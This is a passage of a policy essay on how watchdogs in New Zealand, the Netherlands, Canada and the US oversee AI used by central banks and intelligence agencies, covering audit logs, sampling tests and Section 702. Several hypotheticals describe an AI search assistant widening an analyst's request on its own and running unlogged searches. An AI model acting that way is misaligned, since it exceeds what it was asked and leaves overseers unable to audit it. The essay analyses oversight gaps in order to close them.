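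The Board plans to use "supervisor and evaluator agents", alongside human review, to help detect errors and invented content. These agents may not solve the problem. If they run on the same underlying model as the tool they check, they may miss the errors it makes.

### A small bias in an inflation forecast

Suppose the language model behind the price index described above reads polite announcements of price rises, such as "we are realigning our pricing", as neutral. Companies often word them this way, so the bank's forecast of inflation a year ahead is 0.2 percentage points too low on average. Officials aiming for 2% might then see a forecast of 1.9% when it should be 2.1%.

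Economists look for such a bias by averaging past forecast errors. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent bias remains. If *s* is the typical size (standard deviation) of the random errors and *n* is the number of independent forecasts, the average is uncertain by about *s*/√*n*. By the usual rule of thumb, a bias *b* is detectable once it is twice that uncertainty, which requires *n* = (2*s*/*b*)². The table applies this formula to a bias of 0.2 points, using illustrative values of *s*.

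| Forecast | Typical random error | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One month ahead | 0.2 points | 4 |
| One quarter ahead | 0.5 points | 25 |
| One year ahead | 1.0 point | 100 |

The bank could therefore detect the bias within months if it also affected forecasts for the next month. Detecting it from year-ahead forecasts alone might take a century. The bank may make these forecasts every quarter, but the same surprises affect overlapping forecasts, so each year provides only about one independent test. Even after 100 tests, the bias would have only about an even chance of crossing the threshold.

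Actual errors can be much larger than these. In December 2021 ECB staff projected inflation of 3.2% for 2022, and the result was 8.4%. That 5.2-point miss was 26 times the bias in this example. An economist reviewing such a year would reasonably point to energy prices and the war in Ukraine, and would have no reason to suspect that a text-reading tool had added another 0.2 points.

The bank would do better to evaluate the index separately. If the index accounts for a fifth of the final forecast, a forecast based on the index alone is one point too low. With random errors of 1.5 points, the bank needs nine independent forecasts instead of 100. But it must have stored the index's original output before economists adjusted it, and used the same model for all nine years, though few language models stay in service that long.

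Even this check could miss a bias that changes direction. If the index is too low when inflation is rising and too high when it is falling, the errors average out to zero. The index would then mislead officials most at turning points, when they especially need to know whether to change policy. Economists could detect the bias by checking rising and falling periods separately, but each group would contain fewer forecasts.

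The bank can check for this flaw without waiting to see what happens to inflation. Economists could read 500 company statements, record which ones announce price rises, and compare their answers with the model's. They could also write blunt and polite versions of the same announcement and see whether the index changes. These tests would take weeks, and a risk manager could require them before anyone used the index.

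An outside auditor could run the same test with only access to the model and a set of public company statements. The auditor would not need to see the rate-setting committee's papers or take a view on interest rates. The St. Louis Fed's objection about missing standards would not apply, because there is usually a right answer to whether a company has announced a price rise.

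## Watchdogs with access to secrets: New Zealand, the Netherlands and Canada

An outsider could test a central bank's text-reading model on public company statements, but an auditor needs legal access to secret material to properly test the AI that intelligence agencies use on intercepted messages and stolen databases. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Canada all have expert review bodies with that access. The New Zealand and Dutch bodies published findings in June and July 2026, and the Canadian one has a review under way.

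### New Zealand

Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, oversees the country's domestic security service (the NZSIS) and the agency that intercepts communications (the GCSB). He published a research report on AI rules in August 2024. He then wrote a classified report on how the two agencies use AI, and released a three-page summary of it in June 2026.

*NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) explains that New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act does not mention AI, so the legality of a tool depends on what an agency does with it. An agency can try out a tool on dummy data without authorisation. It needs a warrant to use AI to assist covert surveillance in a private place, but the warrant authorises the intrusion, not the AI.

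Under this approach, the law does not go out of date with each new model, and an agency cannot avoid a warrant by calling its surveillance "analytics". But better software can make old data more revealing. Suppose an agency lawfully collects a million messages and later acquires a tool that can read them all overnight. The intrusion has grown, but the new tool alone would not seem to require a new warrant.

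Horsley found that both agencies had been cautious. Neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large or disorganised data for people to analyse. His "impression" was that both understood the need for a human to verify the AI's output.

This is good news, but sorting is also a decision, because it determines what the analysts read. Suppose a tool sorts 100,000 messages, 50 of which matter, and passes 1,000 to analysts, including 40 of the 50. However carefully the analysts check the 1,000, they never learn about the other ten, which are among the 99,000 rejected messages. An inspector sampling the rejected messages at random would have to read about 26,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten. The inspector could do better by planting 50 messages that obviously matter and counting how many reach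 the analysts. Horsley's summary describes a review of policies, approvals and controls, but does not mention such a test.

Horsley also found guidance on AI scattered across the agencies' document systems. He wanted each tool to have one authoritative, current source of information that staff can easily find. Some documentation was weak, especially on risks, though the agencies told him they were filling some of the gaps. They had set up a group of technical, legal and other specialists to write a risk framework for AI and keep a central list of systems. The framework was unfinished, and Horsley plans to examine which uses it treats as too risky.

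The public summary leaves out technical capabilities and operations, as the law requires, so readers do not learn what the tools are, how often they make mistakes or which risks the agencies had failed to describe. Some of this secrecy is clearly necessary. But the summary also leaves out how many tools Horsley examined and whether his staff had tested any, which would be of very little use to a foreign spy.

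Horsley has since begun discussing with the agencies how his office can keep overseeing their AI. He argues that they should build in support for independent oversight while they are still early in adopting the technology, and the Dutch experience suggests he is right.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch watchdog, a committee called CTIVD, supervises the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD). According to CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the committee has direct access to all relevant information and systems at both services. Their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. It can also enter their premises and hire outside experts.

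In June 2026 CTIVD completed an investigation of bulk datasets, and ministers sent the report to parliament on 1 July. A bulk dataset is a large collection of personal data, sometimes millions of rows, mostly about people the services are not investigating and never will. It might be a phone company's subscriber list, airline passenger records, or data that hackers stole and offered for sale online. The investigation was not specifically about AI, but AI tools could search these datasets and models could learn from them. *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) warns that AI could make the use of bulk datasets both more effective and more intrusive.

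The investigators searched the services' systems for policies, permission requests and internal records, and interviewed staff. They also picked a sample of datasets, concentrating on the riskier ones, and checked the logs of each dataset's use and how the services had handled it at different stages. Senator Grassley, by comparison, had to rely on two letters from the judges he was investigating.

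CTIVD concluded that several important safeguards were not in order. In a number of cases, staff had access to restricted datasets without valid permission, which was unlawful. The services had discovered and reported most of these incidents themselves. This may be a sign of honesty, but it may also mean that their logs were poor, since an inspector who has to rely on poor logs has little chance of finding incidents that nobody reports.

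#### Logs that could not show who had permission

The services' logs showed which employee had retrieved which data. CTIVD considered the logs good enough for tracing a leak, but not for detecting unauthorised use, because they often could not show whether the employee had been entitled to the data at the time. Permission rules change and employees move between departments, and the services had not tracked these changes well enough. The logs also did not distinguish between looking up data and later using it for something else.

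Suppose an analyst searches airline passenger records on 3 March, although her team's permission expired on 28 February. In May she moves to a team that does have permission. An inspector who arrives in September finds the search in the log, checks the analyst's current permissions and sees nothing wrong. Similarly, a lawful search may look unlawful if the analyst has since moved to a team without permission.

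CTIVD's recommendation 7 was to improve the logs and make changes in permissions easier to trace, so that someone can establish afterwards who had rightful access to a dataset and used it. In the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the interior and defence ministers accepted this but said that the level of detail in the logs will depend partly on what is technically feasible, and that changing the systems will take time and staff. They promised CTIVD regular updates but set no deadline.

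#### Using data to "support" intelligence work

Some departments used bulk datasets to support the services' work rather than to produce intelligence directly. They exempted this data from the normal safeguards, so they did not assign it an access level, apply the legal time limits for keeping it or remove what they did not need. CTIVD found this unlawful, because the law contains no such exemption, but accepted that the departments had limited the intrusion in practice by letting only a few staff see the data.

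CTIVD gives improving models or applications as an example of supporting use, but does not say whether any of the unlawful uses were of that kind or what sort of models it meant. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom concluded in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* that the services "appear to be training their own AI" on citizens' data. That may be true, but it goes further than CTIVD's findings. The ministers described the datasets as mainly technical, with very little personal data, and listed test data and code-breaking research among the purposes. Their description neither confirms nor rules out AI training.

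Deleting a dataset does not delete what a model has learned from it. Dutch law generally requires the services to destroy bulk data obtained by hacking or other special powers after 18 months, unless a minister extends the period. If a department had trained a model on such data, the model could keep using patterns from it, and perhaps reproduce some of it, long after the service reported the dataset destroyed.

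Recommendation 9 was to make supporting use lawful. CTIVD suggested that, if the services really need this use, the coming revision of the intelligence law could provide a legal basis, define which purposes count as support, and set suitable safeguards. The ministers accepted the recommendation and agreed that the legal basis was missing. They said they would address it in the revision and offered to discuss with CTIVD what to do until then. They did not promise to stop the practice in the meantime, so the services may be continuing it without a legal basis.

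#### No sign of improper algorithms

CTIVD reported no sign that the services had used improper algorithms to analyse the datasets in its sample. This is only mildly reassuring, because staff in the cases it examined looked up particular details, such as who uses a certain phone number, instead of analysing whole datasets for patterns. AI is less likely to cause trouble in such lookups. CTIVD also based the finding partly on the logs, which it said could not reliably show what staff did with data after retrieving it.

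In September 2025 CTIVD announced a separate, exploratory investigation of AI and automated data analysis at both services. It is meant to give a general picture of how they use these tools and of the risks to citizens. CTIVD can then decide whether to investigate the tools' legality.

#### What the watchdog can enforce

The ministers rejected only one of the 13 recommendations, and it is relevant to AI. CTIVD had asked for a way to decide when the services should assess several datasets together, because combining them can reveal more than each does alone. The ministers replied that this could push harmless datasets into a stricter category merely because someone might combine them with others. That worry is reasonable for datasets such as phone directories, but AI tools are especially good at combining sources, so assessing each dataset separately will increasingly underestimate the intrusion.

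In an internal note that the Dutch government released with its response, civil servants pointed out to the interior minister that thirteen recommendations was an exceptionally high number for CTIVD. They warned him that people might read the report as confirmation that the service does "scary" things with citizens' data.

CTIVD had raised similar problems before, as Heerma (2026), the interior minister, confirmed in August when he and the defence minister answered questions from parliament. The government had introduced extra rules for bulk data after two earlier CTIVD reports. CTIVD now considers the rules adequate but not the way the services apply them. The ministers blamed scattered data and rules, which create paperwork and make human error more likely. They also declined to report such incidents to parliament routinely, outside the annual reports and other existing channels, so members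 of parliament depend heavily on CTIVD to learn about them.

Most of CTIVD's conclusions are recommendations, which ministers may refuse. Since July 2024, however, when a minister lets a service keep a bulk dataset from hacking or another special power beyond 18 months, CTIVD can overrule the extension and have the dataset destroyed. It has not yet needed to do so, but one case shows what a stronger mandate can do. A service withdrew its request after CTIVD said it was considering using this power.

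This power does not cover datasets that the services buy or receive from informants and foreign partners. CTIVD found that these datasets tend to be more sensitive, so the services put them in the restricted categories more often than the datasets it can have destroyed. Its complaints department has separate binding powers, and in 2022 it ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets after a complaint from Bits of Freedom. But the group had to know enough to complain, which is rare in intelligence work.

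CTIVD published all of this without a secret version or annex. It described some working methods in general terms but included every unlawful or careless practice it had found. Rules for handling data are easier to discuss in public than the capabilities of a surveillance tool, but New Zealand's inspector-general could probably have published more than three pages.

### What a log has to record

The Dutch findings apply to any institution that hopes to review its AI after using it. A watchdog with the right to open every system may still be unable to tell lawful from unlawful use, because nobody recorded the facts it needs.

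| What the log records | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| The user, the time and the data retrieved | Who could have leaked a file |
| The permission in force at that moment | Whether the search was lawful |
| What happened to the data afterwards | Whether someone copied it or trained a model on it |
| The steps an AI tool took by itself | Whether the user or the tool chose to search |

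The Dutch services had the first of these and only part of the second and third.

AI tools make the gaps worse. Suppose a service gives its analysts an assistant that searches 20 datasets to answer a question. If the log shows only that the assistant ran a search, a reviewer can't even tell which analyst used it. If the assistant is an AI agent, the reviewer also needs to know what the analyst asked for, because the agent may have widened a legitimate request on its own.

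CTIVD also recommended that the services look into better ways of tracing data through the organisation, so that they can tell which dataset each fact in an intelligence report came from. The same method could show which facts came from an AI summary. The ministers accepted the recommendation but noted that the services would have to weigh the benefit of tracing against the storage it requires.

Detailed logs also create a security risk. A complete record of an intelligence service's searches would show a foreign service everyone it is interested in. This is a reason to guard the logs closely and limit who can read them, rather than to record less. Good logs are also much easier to design into a new system than to add to an old one. CTIVD identified scattered and outdated systems as a major cause of the problems with access, and the ministers expect the repairs to take a long time. New Zealand's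 agencies are at an earlier stage with AI, so they could still avoid most of this work.

### Canada

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is attempting a broader review of how departments define, use and govern AI in their national security work. Its chair, Deschamps, notified the prime minister and 12 other ministers of the review in October 2025 (*Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Deschamps, 2025). The results should identify gaps and risks and provide a baseline for later reviews.

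NSIRA can review national security work anywhere in the federal government, not only at the two intelligence agencies. Marie Deschamps sent copies of the letter to 22 senior officials, including the heads of the tax agency, the nuclear safety regulator and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. This breadth is useful because a watchdog limited to spy agencies would miss AI used for security in unexpected places. But a review of so many organisations may not examine any of them in much depth.

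The law entitles NSIRA to all information the departments hold, including classified material and legal advice, except cabinet confidences. These are, broadly, records of cabinet discussions and the papers prepared for them. The exception should not stop NSIRA from examining a model, its test results or its logs. It could stop NSIRA from finding out why the government approved a risky tool, or whether anyone first warned ministers about its faults. If a cabinet paper contained the only frank assessment of a tool, the reviewers might not see it.

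Deschamps told departments to expect requests for documents, interviews, surveys and access to systems, and said the review "may also include independent inspections of some technical systems". Such inspections could go further than anything described in the published New Zealand and Dutch findings if NSIRA's staff run the tools themselves.

Canada's spy watchdog is reviewing how the country's security agencies use AI, which the public knows little about. The agencies have used AI to translate documents and detect malicious software, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Canadian Press report. In 2024 a federal advisory group urged the agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they use and plan to use. The two main intelligence agencies replied that transparency was important but that their work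 limited what they could disclose.

In July 2026, nine months after the letter, the web page for NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) still listed the review as "In Progress" and contained no findings. The page dates from December 2025, so it does not show how far the reviewers have got.

| | New Zealand | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
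| Subject of the review | AI at two agencies | Bulk datasets at two agencies | AI in national security work across government |
| Access | Classified information about the agencies' AI systems | Direct access to the services' systems | All information except cabinet confidences |
| Published | Three-page summary of a classified report | Full report, with no secret version | Letter announcing the review |
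| Tests of AI models | None described | None described | Inspections possible |

### Can the watchdogs examine a model?

A watchdog needs a good lawyer to review an agency's AI policy, and someone who can work with large databases to compare logs with permissions. To find out whether a tool overlooks important messages, it also needs people who can build a realistic test from secret material, run it and argue about the results with the agency's engineers. These people are scarce, and intelligence agencies and AI companies also want to hire them.

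In early 2026 CTIVD had 30 people and a budget of about €4 million, which also cover complaints unrelated to technology. It stressed in its annual report that it needs solid technical expertise to understand what the services can do with data. CTIVD has excellent legal powers, but its staffing has fallen years behind. The government promised it ten extra posts in 2022, and it could not fill most of them until 2025 because it lacked office space.

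Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) does not use AI in its oversight work. IGIS (2026) explained that it is a small agency with limited resources and security constraints, and has only begun testing AI for administrative, policy and legal tasks. Its computer network runs on a government department's platform, which further limits its choice of tools. Its staff may still be able to examine other agencies' AI, since an inspector can test a translation tool without using one at work. But agencies that adopt AI will produce more searches, summaries and reports, and a small office that reviews them by hand will cover a shrinking share. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a similar shortage of expertise.

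The United Kingdom has tried to solve the problem with a panel of outside experts. They advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers by intelligence agencies, police and other public bodies. The computer scientist Muffy Calder chairs the six-member panel, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. The panel is a cheap way to get advice from people who probably wouldn't take a full-time job at a small watchdog.

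In April 2025 the panel published a set of questions for deciding whether an AI model is a proportionate tool for a task. According to the commissioner's office (IPCO, 2025), the questions cover four stages: concept, development, operation and use of the results. At the first stage, officials ask whether they need AI at all. Later questions concern the data, its biases, who inspects it and what happens after something goes wrong.

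One question is about chains of models, which are easy to overlook. Suppose one model transcribes a phone call, a second translates it and a third flags it as suspicious or not. If each gets 90% of calls right and their errors are independent, all three will be right for only about 73% of calls. An agency that approved each model separately could honestly report 90% accuracy for each without measuring the accuracy of the whole chain.

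The aid is advice, not the commissioner's policy, and the panel cannot bind the judges who approve surveillance warrants. In July 2026 it was still the panel's only listed publication on AI, though IPCO says on its *Technology Advisory Panel* page that much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish. IPCO (2025) also defined its interest in AI fairly narrowly in its spring 2025 newsletter, as concerning the use of investigatory powers, particularly where the technology affects privacy or expands surveillance. Under that definition, a model that misreads lawfully collected messages and leads analysts to investigate the wrong person might not be a priority until someone's privacy is harmed.

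CTIVD has a similar limit, because it judges only whether the services act lawfully. The Dutch Court of Audit and parliament deal with effectiveness. But Dutch law requires the services to handle data carefully, which CTIVD takes to include keeping it accurate. CTIVD might therefore be able to investigate an unreliable model even if nobody had searched data without permission.

Intelligence services share data and run joint operations across borders, but their watchdogs have to work separately. CTIVD meets its foreign counterparts regularly and visited NSIRA in October 2025, but national laws prevent the watchdogs from discussing secret or operational matters with each other. If a Dutch service used a model built by a foreign partner, CTIVD could examine how Dutch staff used it but could not ask the partner's watchdog what data the model was trained on or whether that watchdog had already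 found a fault in it.

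## US intelligence agencies: internal watchdogs and secret rules

The Dutch watchdog can inspect any system at two services and publish the unlawful practices it finds. The United States has 18 intelligence agencies and offices, known together as the Intelligence Community. It also has many more overseers, including inspectors general, congressional committees, a secret court and an oversight board. Each sees only part of what the agencies do with AI. In June 2026 the White House cancelled the main public rules they could have used to judge it.

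### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* why AI makes secret agencies harder to oversee. The first black box is government secrecy. Classification hides most national security decisions from voters, who have to rely on Congress, the courts and officials inside government to check them. Deeks thinks these checks have grown weaker over the past two decades. Presidents have gained power, congressional committees are short of staff and expertise, and judges usually defer to the executive on security.

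The second is the AI system, whose users, and often its programmers, cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation. When a secret agency relies on such a system, outsiders cannot see the decision and the officials who make it cannot fully explain it.

Overseers are supposed to ensure that an agency acts lawfully and effectively, that someone answers for its mistakes, and that officials justify their decisions. Deeks argues that AI makes all of this harder. Suppose an agency puts a man on a watchlist because a model scored him as dangerous. A reviewer with full security clearance might ask whether the law allowed the agency to rely on the score, how often the model is right, who is to blame if it is wrong, and why this man scored as dangerous. An analyst who had made the judgment could at least try to answer, but it may be that nobody knows why the model produced that score.

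Deeks thinks oversight is still possible. Congress could pass a law on high-risk AI modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve each secret operation and report it to the intelligence committees. At a minimum, it could require regular reports on national security AI, as it does for offensive cyber operations. Government lawyers can advise against a model before an agency starts using it. Courts, inspectors general and whistleblowers still matter. She also identifies foreign allies, US states and technology companies as less obvious checks, because they often know some of the secrets and have something the government needs. For example, an ally that dislikes an American targeting tool can put conditions on its cooperation.

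### A surveillance programme with many overseers

The best evidence against Deeks comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a programme with unusually close oversight. Goitein (2026) told the Senate in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* that it lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Agencies also end up with the messages of Americans who talk to those foreigners.

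In April 2026 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) argued that all three branches of government scrutinise the Section 702 surveillance programme and that recent reforms are working. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, reviews each agency's procedures every year and how well the agency has followed them. FBI employees need approval before they search the collected messages for an American. Afterwards a team of seven FBI auditors reviews every such search, and the Justice Department reviews it again, using a log of the search term, the date, the employee and the written justification. An employee suspected of looking up a romantic interest loses access immediately.

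These searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. Between April and November 2024, the first months under a stricter law, 98.5% of the searches complied with the rules. Neither chamber of Congress monitors its own AI users nearly as closely.

But the audits missed a "participants filter" that had been part of an FBI system since 2014. After running a search, an analyst could pick one participant from a menu and see only that person's communications. In August 2024 Justice Department reviewers visiting a field office began to question whether using the filter counted as a new search. By February 2025 they had decided that it did, and the FBI switched the filter off. It later rebuilt the filter to log each use and switched it back on. Nobody can now tell how often analysts used it in the previous decade.

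PCLOB's staff reasonably considered the privacy risk small, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the analyst's first search had already found. But the 98.5% figure covers months when the filter was still running, and it could not include unrecorded searches. The Brennan Center therefore objects that the improvement in compliance "cannot be taken at face value".

The problem may also have spread. On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the programme for a year but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The public learned of this classified ruling only because The New York Times reported it in April, as The American Prospect (2026) noted. The court's previous annual ruling, from March 2025, stayed secret until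 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) released a redacted version that September.

The filter complicates both sides of the argument. Cleared reviewers found the problem and a secret court heard about it, so Deeks's first box is not sealed, but the reviewers took ten years to notice the menu. The audits missed the filter because nobody had built it to keep a record. It was ordinary software that its programmers understood, so better explanations of how AI models work would not have helped.

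Officials can also answer the problem of the second box by testing a model they cannot explain. A customs officer does not know how a dog smells drugs but can count how often the dog is right. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, one contributor similarly calls for practical ways of governing AI instead of theoretical debate. The reviewer in the watchlist example could learn from tests how often the model is right, but would still have to find out whether anyone had done them. The man could not learn from the tests why the model picked him.

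### The 2024 rules and their replacement

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI used in national security systems. The framework and the budget office's rules for civilian AI were together meant to cover every federal use of AI.

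The framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or circulating intelligence analysis based only on AI output without warning readers. It also listed "high-impact" uses, which agencies had to catalogue, assess for risks and monitor. The agencies applied these rules to themselves, so nobody outside could be sure they complied. But because the rules were public, a whistleblower could cite the rule an agency had broken.

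On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework, through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration complained that the old memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers.

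The new memorandum prohibits agencies from developing or using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", the last of which was already prohibited. The American privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that nothing in the memorandum replaces the old lists of banned and high-impact uses. By contrast, Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution.

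Klare has a point. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. That comes closer to addressing misalignment than the budget office's list of AI risks for civilian agencies. But the memorandum makes agency heads responsible for meeting these requirements and assigns no outside body to check that they do.

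A more detailed governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements and a classified annex, was due within 90 days, by 3 September. In early December there still seemed to be no public version. The budget office's civilian rules leave national security systems to "other policy", so a reader looking for that policy now finds a short list of principles and a secret annex.

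NSPM-11 also weakens one of the checks Deeks was counting on. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a temporary waiver. The first rule is reasonable, because a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a system during a rescue mission. A company can still refuse to sign a contract, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, but it would have little leverage once it had signed.

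### The inspector general

An inspector general covers programmes across the Intelligence Community, which employs about 120,000 people and spends roughly $100 billion. The president appoints this official with the Senate's consent. Individual agencies, including the NSA, also have their own inspectors general.

Christopher Fox, the current Intelligence Community inspector general, wrote only briefly about AI in the public version of his office's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026. He wrote that his office's earlier discussions with Congress about the use of AI in the national intelligence director's office had led to several AI provisions in the 2026 Intelligence Authorization Act. His staff had completed five projects and had 12 under way, on subjects such as finances, hiring and insider threats, but he described none of them as an audit of AI. One is an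 inspection of an unnamed "sensitive" programme, so there may be AI work that the public cannot see.

Fox was much more forthcoming about access. By law, his staff are entitled to "direct access" to any information they need, however secret. In practice, he wrote, the office "lacks organic technical access to most records" outside the national intelligence director's own office. His staff have to ask the agency for those records, and the people who respond may be close to the person under investigation or even work under that person. Fox warned that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction", and reported substantive delays.

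This would seriously hamper an investigation of AI. Suppose a whistleblower claims that a translation model at one agency has been mistranslating a dialect for a year. The inspector general would need the model's logs, its test results and a sample of the original recordings. If the manager who bought the model chooses the sample, the inspector general may see only recordings that the model translated well.

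The inspector general's reports also pass through the Director of National Intelligence, who has 30 days to send them to the intelligence committees and may add comments. The director's office also has trouble with its financial records. Outside accountants declined to give an opinion on its 2025 statements because they could not obtain enough evidence.

### An oversight board with one member

PCLOB is the nearest American equivalent to the Dutch and Canadian watchdogs. It is supposed to have five members, but since early 2025 it has had only one, Beth Williams, a Republican. President Trump pressed the board's three Democrats to resign and removed two of them, Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, who both sued.

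In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the removals were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court above it, suspended that ruling in July, so the two did not return. The dispute is over whether Congress ever restricted the president's power to dismiss board members.

The Supreme Court has since made their case much harder. On 29 June 2026 it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, even though the law on that commission explicitly limits dismissals (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The law on PCLOB has no explicit limit. The same day, the court ruled narrowly for Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve because the administration had not let her argue her case before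 firing her, so for now central bankers are better protected from dismissal than PCLOB members.

PCLOB can still publish reports without a quorum. Williams has explained that, shortly before the removals, the full board adopted a policy that lets staff release reports as long as one member remains. The staff used this policy to release the April report on Section 702. Civil liberties groups questioned its findings, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's 2023 report on the same programme included a long dissent by Williams and another Republican, so readers could compare two opinions from people with security clearances, whereas the April report gave them only one.

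The staff are still willing to criticise the agencies. In another 2026 report, they concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and does little to guide how the bureau allocates its resources. But none of the work announced on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page in 2026 reviews the agencies' AI.

### What Congress and the public can see

The intelligence committees have the broadest view. The law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", and they can hold secret hearings, demand documents and cut budgets. They receive the inspector general's classified reports, and the FBI must report each year on how it disciplined employees for improper searches. Members of Congress may attend the surveillance court's proceedings, within limits. But a committee will learn that a model performs badly only if someone measures its errors and reports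 the results, or if a staff member knows enough to ask.

The committees can also persuade Congress not to renew a surveillance law, though this can take months to have an effect. When Section 702 came up for renewal in June 2026, the House did not extend it, and it expired (Michigan Public, 2026). But the surveillance could continue until March 2027 because the court had already approved another year of it (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026).

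The public has to rely mainly on statistics. On 1 April 2026 ODNI (2026) released its annual transparency report on surveillance. The findings it highlighted cover the numbers of foreign targets, searches for Americans and court orders, and none mentions AI. Counting searches also makes more sense when a person types each one. One question to an AI assistant might set off 50 searches, or none if the assistant answers from messages it has already read.

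### From purchase to result

Suppose the FBI buys an AI assistant that searches intercepted messages and summarises them for analysts.

| Step | Who would know | What could go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | FBI managers and lawyers, and the intelligence committees if they ask | Doubts about the tool that nobody wrote down |
| Testing | FBI engineers and perhaps the supplier | Errors on types of message that the test left out |
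| Search | The approver, FBI auditors and the Justice Department, and the court if they report a violation | Searches that the assistant runs by itself |
| Summary | The analyst | Mistakes and omissions |
| Result | Whoever receives the intelligence report | That AI wrote the summary behind it |

AI purchases by intelligence agencies do not appear in the public inventory of federal AI, because the budget office exempts those agencies. NSPM-11 tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, and in their hurry they may measure the wrong thing. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked a small AI company to map fentanyl distribution networks. According to Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, the company's system identified 100% more companies and 400% more people as engaged in illicit activity than older methods did. These figures do not show how many of the additional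 people were innocent.

Testing may improve because NSPM-11 gave the NSA and others until early October to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials. Newer guidance from ISOO (2026), the office that oversees how agencies protect classified information, covers the use of such information with AI tools. That should help prevent leaks, but it won't ensure that the tools write good summaries.

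The search is the most supervised step. If an analyst asks the assistant whom a suspect has discussed money with, it might run 12 searches, three of them for Americans. By the Justice Department's reasoning about the participants filter, each of those three probably needs its own approval and log entry. If the FBI has built the assistant to log only the analyst's question, none of the usual reviews will happen. Auditors would not know if an analyst exploited this flaw to look up a former partner, or if the assistant widened a legitimate request by itself.

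Lawyers have begun to study this problem, for example in the Texas Law Review's *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, goes further in *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* (2026), which suggests that AI could make rules about individual searches pointless. That is too pessimistic if the assistant can reach the messages only through a search system that logs everything, but about right if a model has already processed the whole database and analysts question the model instead of searching.

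An error in the summaries would be harder to catch. Suppose the assistant tends to confuse people who forward a message with those who wrote it. A man frightened by an extremist's threat forwards it to his brother, and the summary says the man made the threat. Even if 20 of 1,000 summaries contain this mistake, both audits will report 100% compliance as long as analysts had a proper reason for all 1,000 searches.

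The analyst could catch the mistake by opening the original message, but the FBI bought the assistant so that analysts would not have to read every message. The 2024 framework would have required a warning to readers on any analysis based solely on AI output. NSPM-11 contains no such rule, although the classified annex might.

A similar error at the NSA could have wider effects. The agency's reporting from Section 702 surveillance contributed to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. The NSA also checks foreigners who apply to travel to the United States for links to terrorism and drug trafficking. A traveller refused entry because of a bad summary would probably never learn that the summary existed. A criminal defendant is better off because prosecutors must give notice when they use evidence from this surveillance, and a defence lawyer can then ask for the original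 messages, but most intelligence is never used in court.

The Justice Department's auditors already have the clearances and the search logs. If the FBI also saved each summary with the messages it was based on, the auditors could check a sample of summaries against those messages every week. If 2% of summaries contained mistakes, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

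## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's contract as a check

Ashley Deeks counts technology companies among the possible checks on secret agencies. In early 2026 one such company, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to national security under two different laws. Two courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

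### From contract to blacklist

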